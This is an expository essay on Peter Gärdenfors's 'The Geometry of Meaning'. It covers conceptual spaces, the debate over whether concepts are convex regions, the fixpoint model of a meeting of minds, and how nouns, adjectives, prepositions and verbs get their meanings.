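# Peter Gärdenfors's "The Geometry of Meaning": word meanings as regions of a space and communication as a meeting of minds

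## The book and the theory of concepts behind it

*The Geometry of Meaning* (2014) is a book by the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors on semantics, the study of what words and sentences mean. Gärdenfors argues that people organise what they perceive and think about in geometric structures, and that words stand for parts of these structures. In his view, meaning arises when people talking to each other bring their structures into sufficient agreement, which he calls a meeting of minds.

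The proposal goes against two traditions. Philosophers of language have usually treated meaning as a relation between language and the world. On this view, a name picks out a thing, a predicate such as "is red" picks out a set of things, and understanding a sentence means knowing the possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which it is true. In his lecture slides *Conceptual Spaces as a Basis for Semantic Modelling*, Gärdenfors objects that there is no evidence that brains represent possible worlds, and that the logic behind this view cannot explain how anyone learns a concept. He also objects that it puts no limit on what a predicate could mean, since any set of things will do. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with the made-up word "grue", which describes things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards, and which is logically as good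 a predicate as "green".

Cognitive semantics, the other tradition, places meanings in the head of the individual speaker. Gärdenfors is much closer to this tradition, but it has trouble with the social side of language. If a word means whatever one speaker has in mind, it is hard to see how two speakers could share the meaning, or how either could get it wrong. Hilary Putnam concluded in 1975 that meanings are not in the head, and treated them as something public. *Meaning and the meeting of minds*, a Mapping Ignorance essay on Gärdenfors's work, replies that a public meaning does little to help a child work out what her mother means by "breakfast". Gärdenfors keeps meanings in speakers' heads but makes them depend on communication between speakers.

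The theory of concepts comes from Gärdenfors's earlier book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), and *The Geometry of Meaning* extends it to language. The first part sets out the theory and uses it to explain how communicators come to share meanings, starting with pointing and ending with a mathematical model of agreement. The second part analyses each word class in turn and then how words combine. The book closes with a short discussion of robots and the Semantic Web, a project to make web content usable by machines.

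### Dimensions, domains and regions

A quality dimension is one respect in which people can compare things, such as weight, pitch or brightness. Each dimension has a shape. Weight runs along a line that starts at zero, time along a line with no starting point, and hue around a circle, since red shades through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back into red.

People cannot see a hue without also seeing its brightness and intensity, but they can judge an object's colour without knowing its weight. A domain is a set of dimensions that people cannot judge separately from one another but can judge separately from all other dimensions. Hue, intensity and brightness make up the colour domain, which Gärdenfors draws as a spindle with black and white at the two tips, the greys along the axis between them, and the most vivid colours around the widest part.

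A conceptual space consists of one or more domains. A particular thing is a point in the space, and points closer together represent more similar things. A concept is a region or a set of regions. Gärdenfors's main claim about these regions is that they are convex, meaning that each contains every point lying between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because a straight line between its two tips passes outside it. The concept "grue" is not convex either, because it combines colour and time, and its region jumps from green to blue at a chosen date.

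Gärdenfors defines two kinds of concept. A property is a convex region of a single domain. Adjectives typically express properties, so "red" stands for a region of the colour domain. An object category, typically expressed by a noun, is a set of regions in several domains, together with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how the regions are correlated. "Apple" involves a region of colours, a region of shapes, a smooth texture and a range of tastes from sweet to sour. One correlation is that green apples are more likely to be sour. The weights can change with the occasion, so that taste matters most to someone eating the apple and colour to someone painting it.

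### Why expect convexity?

Part of the case comes from the psychology of categories. People find some members of a category more typical than others. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than an eagle, and an eagle better than a chicken. The most typical instance is called the prototype. In a conceptual space, it is a central point of the category's region, and instances farther from it are less typical.

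Prototypes can also determine the boundaries. If each point in a space is assigned to its nearest prototype, the space is divided into cells, forming what is called a Voronoi tessellation. Under ordinary Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance of school geometry), every cell is convex. To see why, note that a point x is nearer to prototype p than to prototype q when |x − p|² < |x − q|². Expanding both sides and cancelling |x|² gives 2x·(q − p) < |q|² − |p|². This condition is linear in x, so the boundary between two prototypes is a straight line in two dimensions or a flat plane in three, and the points on either side of it form a convex region. The cell of p is the overlap of the regions on p's side of its boundary with each other prototype, and an overlap of convex regions is convex.

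This arrangement would make concepts easy to store and quick to learn, because a person would need to remember only where the prototypes lie and could estimate a prototype from a handful of examples. There is some experimental support for the link with learning. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2020), in *Ease of learning explains semantic universals*, trained simple neural networks on artificial colour vocabularies and found that the networks learned a vocabulary more accurately the more convex it was. Warglien and Gärdenfors (2013), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, argue that convexity also aids communication by helping speakers with different spaces to agree on a meaning.

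### The evidence from colour words

The best-known direct test is the linguist Gerhard Jäger's *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets* (2010). It used data from the World Color Survey, in which field workers asked speakers of 110 unwritten languages, on average 24 per language, to name each of 330 colour chips. The raw answers are noisy because speakers of the same language draw the boundaries a little differently and some answers look like mistakes. So Jäger first smoothed the data by extracting the ten main patterns of variation across all speakers and colour terms and redrawing each speaker's categories from those patterns alone.

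He then placed the chips in CIELab, a standard three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours tracks how different they look. He fitted a flat plane between every two of a speaker's categories and calculated the share of chips that fell on the right side of every plane separating their category from another. If the categories were perfectly convex and the planes well chosen, the share would be 100%. The mean was 93.9%, compared with 77.9% without the smoothing.

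The 16-point gap raises the possibility that the smoothing produced the convexity. To check this, Jäger randomly scrambled each speaker's colour labels and repeated the whole procedure, including the smoothing, and the mean fell to 65.3%. The number of patterns he kept also made little difference, since with the original labels the mean stayed above 90% for any number up to 35. The convexity is therefore real, but 93.9% is less impressive given that even scrambled labels score 65.3%. The chips also cover only part of the colour domain. Nearly all of them lie on the surface of the colour solid, at the highest intensity available, so the test includes few of the duller colours inside.

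Critics have long suspected that some of the agreement between the survey's languages reflects the influence of Western colonial languages. In *Towards More Realistic Modeling of Linguistic Color Categorization*, Correia and Ocelák (2019) dropped 29 of the 110 languages, 26 because of loanwords or other outside pressure on the colour terms and three because the interviews seemed to have gone wrong. This left 81 languages. Borrowing a colour word would not by itself make a non-convex category convex, so I expect outside influence to matter more for claims about which colours get names than for claims about the shape of the categories.

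### Hernández-Conde's objections

The most thorough attack on convexity is by the philosopher José Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (*Synthese*, 2017). He first argues that prototypes require only star-shaped regions, a weaker condition than convexity. A region is star-shaped if it contains some point from which the straight line to every other point of the region stays inside. A five-pointed star meets this condition, since its centre is such a point, but it is not convex because a line between two neighbouring tips passes outside it.

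If an object belongs to a category because the category's prototype is the nearest one, then so does every point on the straight line from the object to that prototype. Each step along the line towards the prototype shortens the distance to it by exactly the length of the step, and shortens the distance to any other prototype by at most that much, so the category's prototype remains the nearest. This holds for a whole family of distance measures, including Euclidean distance. But the argument covers only lines that end at the prototype, not the line between two marginal members of a category.

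Gärdenfors needs Euclidean distance to get from star-shaped regions to convex ones, and Hernández-Conde doubts that psychologists have found it. Euclidean distance squares the difference on each dimension, adds the squares and takes the square root. Other measures use another exponent in place of 2. With exponent 1, the distance is the sum of the differences, like the distance walked along a grid of streets. In experiments on dimensions that people process together, like those of colour, 2 fits better than 1, but the best exponent need not be exactly 2. Hernández-Conde cites a 1972 study by Handel and Imai in which it was 1.7.

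A small example shows that 1.7 is enough to do damage. Put one prototype at (0, 0) and another at (8, 4). Under Euclidean distance the points (1, 8), (3, 4) and (5, 0) all lie on the boundary, equally far from both. With exponent 1.7 they part ways:

| Point | Distance to (0, 0) | Distance to (8, 4) | Nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) | 8.14 | 8.48 | (0, 0) |
| (3, 4) | 5.30 | 5.00 | (8, 4) |
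| (5, 0) | 5.00 | 5.30 | (0, 0) |

The point (3, 4) is halfway between the other two but falls in the other category, so the category of (0, 0) is not convex. The distances differ by only a few per cent, though, and such a small departure from convexity would be hard to detect in real naming data, which are noisy. The objection refutes the claim that categories are exactly convex, but it does little to weaken the claim that they are roughly convex.

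Unequal weights can do much more harm. Someone who has met hundreds of dogs and only a few foxes may be more likely to call an unfamiliar animal a dog. Hernández-Conde models this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by a weight, such as 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples the person learned the category from. A category learned from one example then has a weight of 2, and a very familiar one has a weight close to 1.

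Suppose the familiar prototype is at 0 on a single dimension, the unfamiliar one is at 10, and all distances to the unfamiliar one are doubled. The boundary between them is then at 6.67, where the distance to 0 is 6.67 and the doubled distance to 10 is twice 3.33. Beyond 10, the doubled distance grows twice as fast as the distance to 0, and the two are equal again at 20. The familiar category therefore covers everything below 6.67 and everything above 20, and the unfamiliar category covers the values in between. Because the familiar category's region is in two pieces, it is neither convex nor star-shaped. The example thus also breaks star-shapedness, the weaker condition that Hernández-Conde prefers, though he recommends it only in a non-obligatory form.

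He also offers cases that don't depend on a special measure of distance. Swans are white or black, and every path from white to black in the colour domain passes through colours that no swan has. Apples are red or green, with orange in between. If "swan" and "apple" each include the colours of their members, their colour regions have gaps.

### Gärdenfors's reply

Gärdenfors (2019), in *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces*, answers that Hernández-Conde has mistaken the status of the claim. Gärdenfors meant convexity as a hypothesis that experiments could refute, not as something that must hold, so a long list of ways it could be false only shows how much empirical content it has. An earlier draft of the reply, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, goes through the objections in more detail. He grants that prototypes alone lead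 only to star-shaped regions, and that other metrics or weights could yield non-convex ones. But whether people's concepts actually behave like that has to be tested experimentally, and he knows of no psychological data in favour of the weighting rule.

He also denies that he is committed to Voronoi tessellations, pointing out that "long" and "heavy" have no prototypes, yet each covers an unbroken stretch of its dimension. This is a fair point, but the nearest-prototype rule was the best available explanation of why regions should be convex. Without it, convexity is a generalisation that rests only on the evidence for it. Jäger (2007), in *The evolution of convex categories*, offers another explanation by deriving convex categories from the way signalling strategies evolve in a population. Hernández-Conde calls the appeal to this result circular because the model assumes Euclidean distance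 from the start. I think that is too harsh. The model can't show that the distance is Euclidean, but it could still explain why speakers would come to sort things by the nearest prototype at all.

Gärdenfors answers that colour does not determine whether a bird is a swan. Shape presumably matters most, and the concept excludes no colour. European explorers who saw black swans in Australia classed them as swans, and people would do the same with a yellow one. The colour region of "swan" is then the whole colour domain, which is trivially convex. This seems right to me as an account of how people classify birds, but it is weaker as a defence of a testable prediction, because a defender could handle any counterexample by saying that the domain in question does not determine the category. The prediction about object categories can be tested only if there is an independent way to tell which domains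 define a category and which merely describe its usual members, and the draft reply does not supply one.

Both men accept in this exchange that convexity does not follow from prototypes, so the claim that concepts are convex depends on data, and the evidence since 2019 is mixed. In *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) reanalysed the World Color Survey and confirmed that its colour vocabularies are highly convex. They then shifted each vocabulary around the hue circle to make 39 rotated versions that no language in the survey uses, and these were highly convex too. They also measured efficiency, meaning how well a vocabulary trades off simplicity against the accuracy with which a listener can recover the intended colour. Only 13% of the real vocabularies were more convex than all their rotated versions, but 93% were more efficient than all of them. The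 most efficient vocabularies possible were also mostly convex, so the convexity of colour words may be a by-product of efficiency.

None of this refutes Gärdenfors, who proposed convexity as a necessary feature of natural concepts, not a sufficient one. But it removes much of the support that colour seemed to give him, since a feature that real and unreal vocabularies share explains little about the real ones. Beyond colour, the evidence is thin. Imel and Zaslavsky mention one favourable study, of how people classify containers by shape, and one awkward case from kinship. Northern Paiute, a Native American language, has terms that grandparents and grandchildren use for each other. Such a term covers relatives two generations up and two generations down, but nothing in between.

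A defender could reply that the relevant dimension is the number of generations between two relatives, whatever the direction, and on that dimension the gap disappears. A defender could also adjust what counts as "between". Gärdenfors (2024), in *Applications of Convexity in Semantics for Natural Language*, holds that colour words and prepositions need polar convexity, which defines "between" by angle and distance from a centre, whereas Jäger had tested colour words with flat planes. Convexity is a risky prediction only where researchers fix the dimensions and the sense of "between" before they look at the words. They can estimate dimensions from people's judgements of similarity, but this does not explain where the dimensions come from. Mapping Ignorance raises the possibility that a dimension is already a concept. If so, it would need a more basic space of its own, and so on down to a first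 set of dimensions that the theory would have to take as given.

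## Meaning as a meeting of minds

### Pointing and joint attention

Gärdenfors starts his explanation of shared meaning with pointing, which needs no words. A child points at a dog because she wants her father to look at it. He follows her finger, and she looks back at him to check that he has seen it. Warglien and Gärdenfors list four conditions for success: the dog is in the child's line of gaze, it is in her father's, she sees that he is looking toward it, and he sees that she is. Psychologists call this state joint attention. Once they reach it, the child can stop pointing and her father can stop searching.

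Each person needs only a belief about the other's attention that fits what they themselves are attending to. That belief may be wrong, since neither has to know the other's mind.

Pointing works only for things in view, so people need words to plan a wall that is not yet built. Gärdenfors and Warglien, in *Cooperation, Conceptual Spaces and the Evolution of Semantics*, suggest that symbolic language evolved because it let people cooperate towards such future goals. On their view, a word directs the listener's attention within her own mental space, much as a finger directs it in a room. Minds meet when two people's representations are compatible enough for the purpose of the exchange, even if they are not identical. For example, a tourist can find a restaurant with a mental map quite unlike that of the local who gave her directions.

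### The fixpoint argument

Warglien and Gärdenfors express this mathematically. Let C₁ be the space of everything that speaker A could have in mind on some topic, and C₂ the same for speaker B. Their joint state is a pair (x₁, x₂), a point in the combined space C₁ × C₂. When A puts her state into words, B interprets them and moves to a new state y₂, so the pair becomes (x₁, y₂). B's answer then changes A's state to y₁, which gives (y₁, y₂). The semantic reaction function maps the pair before the exchange to the pair after it. A meeting of minds is a fixpoint of this function, a pair that the function maps to itself, so another exchange would change neither speaker's state.

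They assume that each person's space is convex and compact. In ordinary Euclidean spaces, "compact" means that the space has a finite extent and includes its own boundary. If each person's space is convex and compact, so is the combined space. They also assume that the reaction function is continuous, so similar states get similar reactions, since nearness in these spaces stands for similarity. In 1910 the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous function from a convex, compact set into itself has at least one fixpoint. Under these assumptions, then, such a pair always exists, and there is at least one possible meeting of minds, whatever the two people are thinking about and however much their spaces differ.

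The one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose a continuous function f takes every number from 0 to 1 to another number in that range. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, the difference f(x) − x starts at zero or higher and ends at zero or lower. Because f is continuous, the difference must equal zero somewhere, and there f(x) = x. If f had a jump, the difference could skip over zero.

An invented example shows that a meeting of minds does not require exact agreement. A and B want to settle what "a warm bath" means on a scale from 31 to 45 degrees Celsius. A is used to 40 and B to 36. After each exchange, each moves to the midpoint between their own usual temperature and the other's latest figure, so A moves from x to 20 + y/2 and B from y to 18 + x/2. From (40, 36) they go to (38, 38), then (39, 37), then (38.5, 37.5), and they settle at about 38.7 and 37.3. They agree exactly at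 38 but then move apart, because each still gives weight to their usual temperature. The final gap of about 1.3 degrees is close enough if neither minds the difference in the bath.

Under a different rule, A adopts B's latest figure, while B overcorrects and goes as far below 38 as A was above it, or as far above it as A was below. The pair (x, y) becomes (y, 76 − x). From (40, 36) they move to (36, 36), (36, 40), (40, 40) and back to (40, 36), and the cycle repeats. The rule meets all the conditions of Brouwer's theorem and has a fixpoint at (38, 38), but A and B never get any closer to it.

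Gärdenfors and Warglien conceded in 2006 that the theorem shows little about what the fixpoint contains or how people could reach it. In the later paper, Warglien and Gärdenfors argue that conversation converges because each informative remark narrows the remaining possibilities. But the result they give guarantees only a set of states that the function maps onto itself, and the four states of the bath cycle are such a set. Conversation does converge if every exchange shrinks the distance between any two possible joint states by at least a fixed proportion. The first bath rule, for example, halves it. This convergence follows from a different theorem, by Stefan Banach, which holds in compact spaces whether or not they are convex.

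### Does agreement need convex concepts?

Warglien and Gärdenfors use the argument to explain why concepts are convex: convex concepts help minds to meet, just as wheels are round because round wheels roll well. However, the convexity condition in Brouwer's theorem applies to the whole space, not to the concepts in it. If someone had a word for baths that are either below 33 degrees or above 43, that concept would not be convex, but the scale from 31 to 45 still would be, so the theorem would still apply.

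Applied to a single concept such as "warm", the theorem guarantees a fixpoint within the concept's region if the region is convex, A and B both start inside it, and no exchange takes either of them out. These conditions assume that A and B already share most of the meaning they are supposed to be working out.

Even the whole space need not be convex. If a disc is bent into a crescent without tearing, every continuous function from the crescent into itself still has a fixpoint. But if the space has a hole, a continuous function may have no fixpoint. Hues, for example, lie around a circle. Suppose that A always takes up B's last hue shifted slightly clockwise, while B copies A's. No pair of hues is stable under this rule. The full colour domain, which includes brightness and intensity, has no hole, so there must be a fixpoint. But at every fixpoint both people have the same shade of grey in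 mind, since grey has no hue to shift, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a meeting of minds about the colours they were discussing.

Warglien and Gärdenfors acknowledge that convexity is not necessary for reaching a fixpoint. They present their argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which ease of communication would explain why concepts are generally convex. The strength of that inference depends on how good the rival explanations are. Imel and Zaslavsky's finding that the most efficient colour vocabularies are mostly convex suggests one rival. That explanation is also based on communication, but it does not involve fixpoints and is supported by measurements of real languages.

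### Discrete words and continuous thoughts

Talking in words seems to conflict with the assumption of continuity. As a speaker's idea of a bath changes gradually from warm to hot, she has to switch words at some point, and the listener's reaction may change abruptly.

Warglien and Gärdenfors answer with a theorem about approximation. They divide a space into triangles, or their equivalents in other dimensions, with the prototypes of neighbouring categories at the corners. They then need to specify only where the function takes each corner, because weighted averages fill in the rest. For example, suppose the function takes the prototype of "warm" from 38 degrees to 37, and that of "hot" from 43 to 41. The point 40 is two-fifths of the way from 38 to 43, so it goes to 38.6, which is two-fifths of the way from 37 to 41. If the division is fine enough, this method can approximate any continuous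 function, and speakers need to remember only the prototypes. Where the division is too coarse, they can move to finer categories, for example from "dog" to "terrier".

This shows that a limited stock of words can approximate a continuous function, but not that words work this way in real conversations. A listener who hears only "warm" can't tell how close the speaker's idea is to "hot", so he has no weights for the averaging. The answer works better for longer exchanges, in which people can say "a bit warmer than that", gesture and change their tone of voice. Warglien and Gärdenfors count all of these as part of communication.

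### Agreement without understanding

Two people can also settle on a fixpoint and still misunderstand each other. Warglien and Gärdenfors give the example of a small child who confuses being older with being taller. Her mother tells her that an adult is older than an adolescent. The child takes this to mean that the adult is taller, and nods. Both are satisfied until the adolescent turns up and is taller than the adult.

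The example shows a tension in the definition. Warglien and Gärdenfors first say that minds meet when the representations are compatible enough for the goals of the exchange, but they later say it is enough that both speakers believe they understand each other. The mother and child meet the second standard and may well fail the first. The mathematics does not resolve this tension, since a fixpoint is only a state that further talk would leave unchanged. Gärdenfors and Warglien also describe simulations by Edwin Hutchins in which linked agents interpret unclear signals from their surroundings. Peer pressure often leads the agents to a shared interpretation, whether or not it is true.

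### The colour game

A model by Jäger and Robert van Rooij shows in more detail how words could acquire shared meanings. A signaller sees a randomly chosen colour, which the receiver cannot see. She sends one of a fixed number of messages, and the receiver then picks a colour. The closer his colour is to the original, the more both players earn.

If the signaller knows which colour the receiver picks for each message, her best strategy is to send the message whose colour is nearest to the one she sees. This divides the colours into the cells of a Voronoi tessellation. The receiver's best strategy is to answer each message with the colour that is on average most similar to the colours in that message's cell, usually one near the middle. The players are in a Nash equilibrium when neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

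An invented example shows how the two strategies adjust to each other. There are two messages, and the shades of grey run from 0 to 12, all equally likely. If the receiver starts by answering with shades 2 and 6, the signaller puts her boundary at 4, halfway between them. The middles of her two cells are 2 and 8, so the receiver switches to those answers, and the signaller moves her boundary to 5. The boundary then moves to 5.5 and 5.75 and approaches 6, while the receiver's answers approach 3 and 9. There are always two words, but their meanings shift gradually, which is why Warglien and Gärdenfors use the game to show that discrete words and continuous adjustment are compatible.

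Hernández-Conde argues that a closely related model of Jäger's is circular, and the objection applies to this game too, because it also assumes Euclidean distance. Gärdenfors replies that Hernández-Conde wrongly takes him to assume that all categories come from a Voronoi tessellation, but this doesn't address the assumption about distance. The game does derive the nearest-colour rule, because that rule is the signaller's best strategy under any measure of distance that determines similarity.

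The game has other limits as a model of minds meeting. Both players have the same colour space, so it does not show that people with different spaces can agree. It also has an equilibrium in which the signaller always sends the same message and the receiver always gives the same answer, so the game can be stable without any communication. Strößner notes in *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces* that Jäger's argument suits properties such as colours but is hard to extend to most noun concepts, such as "apple", which cover several domains.

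### The maze experiment

Warglien and Gärdenfors cite an experiment by the psychologists Garrod and Anderson (1987) as evidence that real speakers adjust to each other. In *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, pairs of Glasgow undergraduates played a computer game in separate rooms, talking as they played. Each player had to move a marker through a maze of boxes and paths to a goal, but could not see the other's marker. Gates blocked some of the paths. To get the gates changed, a player needed the partner to move onto a box marked only on the player's own screen, so the two had to keep telling each other where they were.

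The 29 pairs played 56 games and produced 1,396 descriptions of locations, which fell into four types. The examples all describe the same box.

| Type | Example | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Path | "go two along and two up" | 36.8% |
| Coordinate | "I'm at C 4" | 23.4% |
| Line | "third box from the right" on the "third bottom line" | 22.5% |
| Figural | "top left-hand corner" of a rectangle | 17.3% |

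Different pairs used the same words differently. Some used "row" only for boxes arranged horizontally, and others only for those arranged vertically. Within a pair, though, the players' descriptions became more alike. The researchers compared two games for 20 pairs. Both players mainly used the same type of description in 10 pairs in the first game and in 19 in the second. By chance, 28% or 29% of pairs would have matched.

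The players rarely arrived at a shared scheme by discussing it. The lecture slides *Interaction and communication(2)* (2005) report that players explicitly negotiated how to describe the maze only 15 times in the 56 games. In nine of these cases they already shared a scheme, and the negotiated schemes lasted no longer than the others.

These results fit the theory but do not test it, because Garrod and Anderson did not measure anyone's conceptual space or compare convex concepts with non-convex ones. The results could also have a simpler explanation, since speakers tend to copy the form of description their partner has just used. If the pairs had failed to settle on a shared form, that would not have counted against the theory either, because a fixpoint can exist without the players reaching it. A real test would give some pairs a domain with a hole in it, such as a ring of hues with no greys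 in the middle, and others a convex domain of similar difficulty. If the shape of the space matters, the pairs given the domain with a hole should fail to settle more often.

### Negotiating a meaning

In the maze both players wanted the same thing, and any shared scheme would do. This is not true of people who disagree about what a word should mean. In *Levels of communication and lexical semantics*, Gärdenfors (2018) distinguishes three levels of communication: instruction, the coordination of common ground (what both speakers take for granted) and the coordination of meaning. "Put the chicken in the oven" is an instruction, and telling someone that the chicken has arrived adds to the common ground. Speakers coordinate meaning when they find that they have been using "chicken" in different senses.

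That happened in a New York court case of 1960, which Warglien and Gärdenfors cite as a failed meeting of minds. A Swiss company had ordered chicken from an American seller and expected young birds suitable for frying. The seller shipped older birds fit only for stewing. They had agreed to the same contract and discovered the difference only on delivery. The court found for the seller, because the buyer had not shown that "chicken" had the narrower meaning.

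In *Meaning Negotiation*, Warglien and Gärdenfors model such conflicts as bargaining. Suppose two people want to agree on what counts as a strong beer, in a space with one dimension for bitterness and one for alcohol. Each has a preferred point and accepts any other within a certain distance, so each person's acceptable meanings form a circle. If the circles overlap, agreement is possible, and the best compromises lie on the straight line between the two preferred points. They settle on the midpoint if both would lose equally from failing to agree; otherwise, the one with less to lose gets a meaning closer to their own. In an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Warglien, players who showed early that they would not give way were more likely to get their own code adopted.

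If the circles do not overlap, the two may still agree about alcohol and leave bitterness open, or one may persuade the other that bitterness hardly matters. Bargaining can also make things worse. Warglien and Gärdenfors describe a model by LiCalzi and Maagli in which two people each draw a line dividing a circle into two categories, then have to agree on a single line. If their lines cross and each considers only their own losses, they can end up reclassifying cases they had already agreed on.

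### Putnam's objection

On this account, a word's meaning can depend on which speaker is less willing to adjust. Externalists, who hold that meaning depends partly on the world outside speakers' minds, will object that the account leaves that world out. Their best-known argument comes from Putnam, who claimed that "meanings ain't in the head". He imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different chemical from H₂O that looks and tastes the same. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her double on the other planet could have been alike in every thought, yet her word "water" referred to H₂O and her double's to XYZ.

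Warglien and Gärdenfors reply that meanings are in the heads of language users, when their minds meet. Meaning does not require reality, since people can understand each other when they talk about pure fantasies. Reality still matters because it affects the payoffs of communication, which are what speakers gain or lose by an agreement. If two people have arranged to meet in a large square, any spot will do as long as both choose the same one. But if it is raining and only one spot has shelter, they have a reason to choose that spot. Similarly, a shared meaning that fits the world badly can leave speakers worse off, which gives them a reason to change it.

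The point about fantasies is good, since Putnam's argument about water does not carry over easily to unicorns. But appealing to payoffs does not answer the argument about water. In 1750, H₂O and XYZ quenched thirst and put out fires equally well, so the payoffs on the two planets were the same. The speakers' minds also met in the same way. If the two words referred to different liquids, neither the meeting of minds nor its payoffs can explain the difference.

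An externalist can make a similar point about the child who confuses older with taller. She had already misunderstood her mother before the adolescent came into view, when the misunderstanding hadn't yet caused either of them any trouble. Gärdenfors has a better answer here. The combined space can include any number of speakers, so the child's use of "older" can be wrong because it doesn't fit the use the rest of her community has settled on. This answer doesn't help with "water", because on each planet the whole community agrees.

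Gärdenfors could accept this and say that the two communities mean the same by "water", although the word picks out different liquids. The meaning of a word would then no longer determine what the word is true of. Someone who wants to explain how people learn words and coordinate their actions may accept that consequence. Putnam rejected it because he assumed that words with different references differ in meaning.

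## What nouns, adjectives, prepositions and verbs mean

### One word, one domain

Speakers, and children hearing a word for the first time, can settle on its meaning more easily if it has few possible meanings to begin with. Gärdenfors (2014) proposes a strict limit in *A semantic theory of word classes*. His single-domain thesis is that every content word other than a noun draws its meaning from only one domain. (Content words describe something, unlike grammatical words such as "the".) So no adjective means "red and tall", and no verb means "walk and burn". Convexity also excludes meanings such as "red or green" and "crawl or run".

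In *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, Gärdenfors (2024) uses the thesis to help explain why children learn words so fast. Suppose a child can tell apart ten domains, such as colour, size and temperature. If a new adjective could draw on any combination of these domains, she would have 1,023 possibilities to consider, compared with ten if it could draw on only one.

This argument would be more convincing if nouns were hard to learn. The limit does not apply to nouns, yet they make up a large share of English-speaking children's first words. Gärdenfors could reply that the properties of objects are correlated. Things with feathers usually have beaks, so a child who notices an object's properties in one domain can learn those in other domains with little extra effort.

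The same reply creates a difficulty for the thesis, because the domains behind an adjective or a verb can also be correlated. As a fruit ripens, its colour, taste and softness change together. Warglien, Gärdenfors and Westera (2012), in *Event structure, conceptual spaces and the semantics of verbs*, say that speakers form a further domain, ripeness, in response, and that "ripen" expresses a change in it. But people can judge a plum's colour without tasting it, so colour and taste are separate domains by Gärdenfors's definition. If any two correlated domains can be treated as forming a third, almost no word could refute the thesis. Warglien and colleagues accept that the strength of the thesis depends partly on how researchers identify domains, and that a verb like "party" is hard to assign to a domain.

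### Combining nouns and adjectives

In the simplest combinations, an adjective narrows one of the noun's regions. "Rectangle" restricts shape but not colour, and "blue" restricts colour. "Blue rectangle" means the product of the two regions, which contains every pairing of a blue shade with a rectangular shape. The product of two convex regions is also convex.

Gärdenfors treats "tall" as a region that speakers rescale to a contrast class, which for "tall chihuahua" is the other chihuahuas. Without rescaling, the phrase would describe nothing, since no chihuahua is among the tall things of the world. Suppose that chihuahuas stand between 15 and 24 centimetres high, and that "tall" covers the top third of the relevant range. A tall chihuahua is then one above 21 centimetres. For Great Danes between 71 and 86 centimetres, the boundary would be 81 centimetres.

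In "stone lion", the adjective conflicts with most of the noun's meaning. A stone object has no diet, fur or behaviour, so the phrase loses those domains and keeps little more than the lion's shape. In "stone wall", the noun keeps its whole meaning. The two phrases have the same grammar, so a listener has to know about lions and walls to interpret them correctly.

Bolt, Coecke and colleagues (2017), in *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I*, object that this approach gives no systematic way to use grammar. "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" contain the same words, and so the same regions, but mean different things. In their model, a word's grammatical type determines what kind of geometric object it stands for. A noun is a convex region in a space of things. A transitive verb is a relation with three slots, for the subject, the object and the meaning of the whole sentence, and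 the grammar determines which noun goes into which slot.

They also require these relations to respect convexity. If a relation links x to y and x′ to y′, it must link any mixture of x and x′ to the same mixture of y and y′. A convex input region therefore yields a convex output region. Any two output points come from two input points. Mixtures of those input points also lie in the input region, so the relation puts the matching mixtures of the output points in the output region. This explains how word order can matter, but someone still has to specify the relation for each word. The relation for "stone", for example, must already encode that stone things do not eat.

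In *Some Remarks on Event Structure, Conceptual Spaces and the Semantics of Verbs*, Krifka makes a related complaint about Gärdenfors's work on verbs: Warglien and colleagues do not show, even with an example, how their word meanings would feed into the rules that formal semantics uses to compute the meaning of a sentence from its parts. Those rules are successful, but formal semantics has little account of what the smallest parts mean, and Krifka considers the geometric approach a promising way to fill this gap.

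### Prepositions

Locative prepositions indicate where something is relative to a landmark. Gärdenfors describes their meanings by distance and direction from that landmark. "Near the tower" covers short distances in every direction, and "behind the tower" covers a range of directions at any distance.

This choice of coordinates makes the regions convex. Suppose "far from the tower" begins at 40 metres, and two people stand 50 metres away, one due north and one due east. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only about 35 metres from the tower, so the region is not convex under the ordinary definition. Under polar convexity, the points between the two people lie on the arc from north to east, all 50 metres from the tower, so they are all far from it.

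Prepositions such as "across" and "into" describe paths instead of places. Other prepositions, such as "on", fit the single-domain thesis less easily. A cup is on a table partly because the table holds it up, so the meaning involves force. But support alone is not enough, because a lamp that hangs from a beam by a chain is not on the beam, even though the beam supports it. The meaning of "on" therefore seems to involve both force and place.

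### The model of events

Gärdenfors starts his account of verbs with how people represent events. In the model of Warglien and colleagues, an event involves at least a patient, the thing affected, and two vectors. The force vector represents the cause of the change, and the result vector represents the change in the patient's properties. Most events also have an agent that produces the force, though falling and raining do not.

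Their main example is Oscar pulling a sledge to the top of a hill. Oscar is the agent, the sledge is the patient, his pull is the force vector, and the sledge's change of place is the result vector. The two vectors are not parallel because gravity and friction also act on the sledge. Suppose Oscar pulls with 100 newtons on a rope that rises 30 degrees more steeply than the hill. About 87 newtons act up the slope, and 50 act away from it. If the sledge is heavy enough, gravity keeps it on the snow despite those 50 newtons. It then moves up the slope rather than in the direction of the rope, as long as gravity and friction together hold it back with less than 87 newtons.

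The result vector can lie in a domain other than physical space, such as temperature when someone heats soup. It can also have zero length, as when a prop keeps a wall from falling and the forces balance. The agent and the patient can be the same, as when Susanna walks. The forces may be social, such as threats or commands. An agent who acts intentionally also has a goal, which the model represents as a region of desired results. A child may hammer on a radiator to make noise, while a plumber may hammer on it in the same way to get it working.

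### Push or move

Force and result belong to different domains. If a verb can draw on only one domain, it can express the force or the result, but not both. "Push" expresses a force without specifying whether anything moved, while "move" expresses a change of place without specifying what caused it. Linguists already distinguished manner verbs such as "wipe" from result verbs such as "clean", and Warglien and colleagues claim that the single-domain thesis explains why the two groups exist.

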